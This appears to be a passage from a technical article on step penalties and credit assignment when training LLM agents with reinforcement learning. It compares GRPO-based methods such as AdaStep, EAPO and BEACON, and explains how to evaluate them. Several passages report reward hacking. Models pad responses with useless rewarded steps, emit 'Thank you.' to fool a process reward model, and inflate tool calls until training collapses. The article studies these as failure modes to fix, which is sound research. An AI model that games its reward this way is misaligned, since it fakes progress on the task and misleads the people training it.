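The charge doesn't remove the inherited credit from any one rollout. Leaving out the charges that every rollout pays, the average return is 0.39. Re-reading receives 0.98 − 0.39 = +0.59 in a success and −0.02 − 0.39 = −0.41 in a failure, and the average is

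0.4 × 0.59 + 0.6 × (−0.41) = −0.01

A discount has a similar effect, and an extra step reduces the expected return more as the agent succeeds more often. The agent never gains from failing sooner under a discount, because a discounted reward of 0 is still 0. A length penalty applies to tokens instead of actions, so it also discourages long reasoning within a step.

Any uniform per-step penalty can discourage a check that is worth making. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent still benefits from reading an unread file that raises the chance of the right fix from 0.4 to 0.7. But suppose the agent has improved and now writes the right fix 99 percent of the time, and running the tests before submission would catch the remaining errors. Running them raises the expected reward by only 0.01, less than the penalty, so the agent learns to skip them. Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad a failure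 is compared with the time an extra step takes. A penalty of 0.02 makes one step equivalent to losing a fiftieth of the reward for a successful repair. If a broken repair takes up an hour of someone's time and a test run takes five seconds, the penalty should be about 0.0014, well below the 0.01 gained by running the tests.

GRPO can spoil even a correctly priced charge. Set it at 0.001, and suppose four of eight rollouts run the tests first. In 96 percent of such groups all eight succeed, so the returns differ only by the charge. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives −1 to each rollout that ran the tests and +1 to each that didn't. In nearly all the other groups, one untested repair fails, and each tested rollout receives about +0.38. The expected total for running the tests is

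0.96 × (−4) + 0.04 × 1.5 ≈ −3.8

Training therefore removes a check whose benefit is ten times its penalty. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation avoids the problem.

The same division causes problems on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail, the shortest ones receive positive advantages, and the agent learns to give up early. Penalizing steps only in successful attempts prevents this, but it does not discourage wasted steps in failed ones.

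### What penalties have done to accuracy

Published results conflict on whether penalizing tool calls reduces accuracy. OTC, a 2025 method, lowers the reward when an agent makes more tool calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that OTC reduces redundant calls without sacrificing correct answers. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested OTC on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of one call per problem. It found that accuracy fell consistently, including a 14.2 percent drop in exact matches. AdaTIR's own penalty, which depends on the difficulty of the problem, reduced calls on AIME 2024 by 44.4 percent and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, or two of the 30 problems.

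Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, also vary the penalty with difficulty. Their method, EAPO, generates 16 rollouts per question and forbids tools in at least two of them, to see whether the model can answer unaided. It then multiplies each rollout's reward by

d + (1 − d) · exp(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of the 16 rollouts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in the rollout, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct rollout, and β is 1. One call more than c_min reduces a correct rollout's reward by 8 percent if only two of the 16 rollouts succeeded, and by 59 percent if 15 did.

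That is a large penalty on easy questions. Suppose half the rollouts make one tool call, and the call raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.8. Then d is 0.3, and a right answer with the tool receives a reward of about 0.56 if some rollout succeeded without it. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.45 with the tool and 0.6 without it, so EAPO discourages a call that halves the error rate.

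With a 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO's average accuracy over nine benchmarks was about 4 points higher than GRPO's, and it made 18 percent fewer tool calls. The whole reduction came from question answering, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. In mathematics they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The trained agent had hardly learned to solve easy math problems without tools. On GSM8K it still made about one call per problem and solved 92.0 percent, although the untrained model solved 90.2 percent with no tools.

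Removing EAPO's penalty raised the number of calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the F1 score from 54.1 to 51.2, which means many of the extra calls were useless or harmful. But accuracy also fell when the researchers set β too high. They cite two 2025 studies of length penalties, GRPO-LEAD and *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, as evidence that a uniform penalty often hurts performance on problems that need long reasoning.

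A penalty can also target particular tool calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question. After training, the agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of GSM8K problems with the tag and on 0.9 percent of the same problems without it.

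Here a useful habit has spread to tasks where it doesn't help, as with the agent that reads known and unknown files alike. The searches had helped the agent answer factual questions, so the credit they received there was correct. When the researchers put code-related tags on the mathematics problems instead, the agent did not start running needless code on factual questions. It had made little progress in mathematics during training, and the researchers suggest that an agent starts using a tool needlessly only if it has learned to use that tool well.

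Yang and colleagues then had a language model use the question, the type of tool and the input to judge whether each call was necessary, and they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The search rate on tagged GSM8K problems fell to 0.2 percent, and accuracy rose from 83.0 to 92.8 percent. None of these problems needed a search, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would also reduce useful searches.

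### Shrinking unreliable step estimates

AdaStep, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs neither a charge nor a judge. It starts from GiGPO, which adds a step advantage A^S to the episode advantage A^E, and gives the step advantage a separate weight for each state:

A = A^E + w(s) · A^S

w(s) = Var[Q(s, a)] / Var(R | s) = 1 − E[Var(R | s, a)] / Var(R | s)

The first fraction is the share of variation in returns explained by the choice of action. A program can calculate the second form from existing rollouts by comparing how much returns vary after the same action with how much they vary overall. The weight minimizes the mean squared error between the weighted step advantage and the true advantage if the returns from a state are independent.

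In the repair example, the chance of success is the same with or without re-reading, so the weight at that step is 0. The choice of fix determines the outcome, so the weight there is 1. With GiGPO's divisor set to 1, the step advantages in a successful rollout become 0 for re-reading, 0.6 for the fix and 0 for submission, which equal the true advantages. But AdaStep still adds the episode advantage of 0.6 to every step, so the totals are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6. Re-reading loses half of the credit it inherited under GiGPO.

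In the household task where the agent cleaned a pot it should have cooled, AdaStep changes the credit for the cleaning from +4.13 to +0.86 in the successful rollout and from −0.74 to −0.56 in the three failures. In the shopping task, it changes the credit for the correct click on a flavour from +3.33 to +1.07 in a short rollout and from −1.51 to +0.35 in a long one. If both successes have the same episode advantage, these figures imply a weight of about 0.15.

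Shrinking also weakens credit that an action deserves. When the agent has not yet read the file, the choice to read explains only 9 percent of the variation in returns. The average step advantage for reading therefore falls from 0.15 to about 0.014, while the fix keeps its full step advantage. The average update still favours reading, because the episode part of the advantage favours it and the weight doesn't depend on the action. But early decisions with uncertain results gain less from AdaStep than late ones.

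The estimated weight is also too high in small groups, because chance alone makes the averages of two actions differ. If four rollouts re-read the file and four don't, the estimate averages 1/7 instead of 0. With two of each, the smallest group for which the program estimates a weight, it averages 1/3. If any action has only one return, the program uses a weight of 1, which leaves GiGPO's estimate unchanged when there is the least evidence. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because it gave the highest success rates. Using 0 instead lowered success from 97.6 to 92.2 percent in ALFWorld and from 82.4 to 80.1 percent in WebShop.

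The gains over GiGPO in percentage points, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.6 | +0.7 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.0 | +4.8 | +0.5 |

The ScienceWorld test used only eight simple tasks. AdaStep added about 1 percent to the time spent calculating credit, so it adds almost no time where GiGPO already works. On 3,666 groups of recorded WebShop returns, its step advantages had about a third less error than GiGPO's when compared with averages from held-out returns. The researchers did not count redundant steps, so we don't know whether the agents took fewer of them.

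### Matching the correction to the task

Two further methods need more than repeated states. One of them, BEACON, from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), needs subgoals that a program can detect, such as picking up an object. It gives each action before a subgoal a reward that shrinks by 5 percent for every step between the action and the subgoal. It subtracts the average reward per step among rollouts that reached the same subgoal, and adds the GRPO advantage.

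In the apple task, suppose picking up the apple is the first subgoal and earns 1. The 15 useless fridge inspections then earn between 0.25 and 0.51, and the 30 steps up to that point average 0.52. Every inspection is below average even if the comparison includes no other rollouts. Without other rollouts, however, the GRPO part outweighs this shortfall, because it is at least +0.38 for a success in a mixed group of eight.

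*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment that can restart. The model reviews a finished rollout, identifies the turn where the trouble began and tries again from there using its own advice. Half the rollouts are ordinary and half are retries, so the total is the same as in standard training. The update leaves out the turns before the restart, so redundant steps there gain no credit from a successful retry. The model can also retry an inefficient success, but only if it notices the inefficiency itself.

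The table lists a reasonable first choice for each kind of resource.

| What is available | What to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final result | A small charge per step on successful rollouts | Discouraging rare but valuable checks |
| States that recur exactly | AdaStep | Too few returns per action |
| Detectable subgoals | BEACON | Ignoring useful work that completes no subgoal |
| A restartable environment | Branching, sibling rollouts or R3L | Many extra turns |
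| Replayable actions | Deleting steps, as in TrajEvolve | Mislabelling searches and interchangeable steps |
| A reliable judge | Role labels, or a charge per unnecessary call | Misjudging steps in successful rollouts |
| Known answers | Asking for an answer before and after a tool call, as in TACO | Crediting several calls with one result |
| Spare compute | More continuations per step, or longer ordinary training | Precision that training doesn't need |

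Most engineers should try the penalty first and switch to a targeted method if the agent starts skipping checks it needs. They should test a judge on hand-labelled steps from successful rollouts before using it in training, because TRIAGE's judge lowered the success rate below plain GRPO's when it answered without written reasoning.

Branching takes too much compute for training on most long tasks, but it works well as an audit. Eight continuations on each side are too few to judge one re-reading, but averaging over 200 re-readings from separate rollouts reduces the standard error from 0.245 to 0.017. With 3,200 continuations, an engineer can therefore detect whether re-reading changes the success rate by more than about three percentage points on average.

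### Loss of exploration

An agent may need a tool during training even if it rarely uses it afterwards. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found this in agents that answer questions about images. Their tool use fell towards zero during ordinary training while accuracy improved, but removing the tools from the start lowered the final accuracy. A strong early penalty on tool use could therefore do lasting harm to an agent that would have given up the tool anyway. Rewarding successful tool use kept the calls frequent but raised accuracy only modestly.

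Penalizing only the calls above a set limit is milder than penalizing every call. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the limit at one and a half times the number of calls in a reference solution, so if the reference solution uses four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. This leaves room to gather information, but requires a reference solution for each task.

### Agents that pile up rewarded steps

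If a method rewards good steps, an agent may produce more of those steps instead of finishing the task. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation* with a process reward model trained on human labels. The usual calculation credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, adding a correct but useless step that scores 0.9 raises the total from 2.4 to 3.3.

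In one training example, a response began with three steps of general thinking and continued with six solution steps, some of them wrong. The sum rewarded the thinking and penalized the wrong solution steps, and the model learned to produce general thinking without solving anything. Training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

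Their alternative, PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to the lowest-scoring one receives the lowest score as its return, and every later step receives 0. The useless fourth step now adds nothing, because the minimum is still 0.6. Padding is therefore no longer rewarded, but it isn't penalized either. A redundant step before the lowest-scoring one still receives that step's score, which is another form of inheritance.

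With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached an average of 49.3. At step 270 the model began to get high scores in another way, by writing "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without any information about whether a solution would follow. Supplying the true answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3.

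In a separate run with doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

Tool-using agents show similar behaviour. *ASTRA* (2026) compared rewarding an agent for the share of sub-tasks it solved (recall) with rewarding it for making few wrong or irrelevant calls (precision). With recall alone, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed, while precision alone sharply reduced the number of turns. Combining the two kept both training and the number of turns stable. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a reward for calls that matched the goal kept rising late in training while the reward for right answers collapsed. This did not happen when the reward for calls also depended on the information each call returned.

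Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success removes the incentive to add redundant steps, because the changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one however many steps the agent takes. This works only if negative changes count too. If an agent earns credit for repairing a program but loses none for breaking it, it can repeatedly break and repair the same program and earn credit each time.

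### Testing the correction

A test should begin with hand-labelled steps from the agent before and after the correction. The labellers should not know which version produced a step or whether the rollout succeeded. *Making Every Tool Call Count* applied a workable scheme to 300 rollouts per model. Each call receives the first label that fits, in this order: redundant, off-goal, wrong tool, evidence returned but unused, or necessary and used.

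A fall in the redundant share from 20 to 15 percent equals two standard errors when about 460 steps from each version are labelled. These steps should come from as many different rollouts as possible, because 15 inspections of one fridge amount to one observation. The number of redundant steps per task also matters, because adding useful steps lowers the share without removing any redundant ones.

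Both versions should attempt the same tasks, with a record of success, turns and tokens for each. Average length alone can mislead. Suppose successes take 10 turns and failures run to a limit of 50. If success rises from 80 to 90 percent, the average falls from 18 turns to 14 without any change in how the agent solves a task. Comparing lengths only on tasks that both versions solve avoids this error.

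The tasks should include some where the suspect step is useful. If that step is re-reading a file, another process could change the file in one task out of ten. A good correction would reduce re-reading only where the file is unchanged. *Learning When Not to Act* recommends mixing easy and hard questions, because most benchmarks contain few questions that an agent could answer without tools.

The corrected agent then needs comparison with three others, each trained with the same total computing time, including any time spent on judges or replays:

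| Training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training for longer | The extra compute caused the gain |
| A length penalty tuned to give the same average length | Any pressure towards shorter rollouts would have worked |
| The same correction with step labels shuffled within each rollout | Uneven credit worked, whichever steps received it |

The shuffled version matters most for a claim about credit, because shuffled scores shortened the answers in RECAP's tests as much as correct scores did.

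Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be luck. Ten runs of each reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

### Why published gains don't give a ranking

Five of the methods described so far report ALFWorld results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alongside results for GiGPO:

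| Method | Success | GiGPO in the same paper | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStep | 97.7 | 92.7 | +5.0 |
| TrajEvolve | 95.3 | 88.3 | +7.0 |
| GraphGPO | 95.3 | 94.3 | +1.0 |
| BEACON | 94.5 | 90.8 | +3.7 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 90.8 | +0.6 |

AdaStep has the highest success rate and TrajEvolve the largest gain. But GiGPO's results differ by 6 points between papers, which is more than most of the gains. PPO's results differ far more, from 43.2 percent in the AdaStep paper to 80.4 percent in the BEACON paper. A method can appear to have a larger gain only because its developers ran a weaker version of the baseline.

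The papers also use different step limits. Wang and colleagues allow 30 steps per WebShop task, twice the limit in GiGPO's original settings. Their WebShop success rates for PPO, RLOO and GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model are 68.7, 65.7 and 66.1 percent, the same as in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning*. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match to a tenth of a point for all three methods, so some of these figures are probably copied from older results, possibly obtained under the shorter limit. To rank the methods fairly, one group would have to run them all with the same model, tasks, step limit and computing time.
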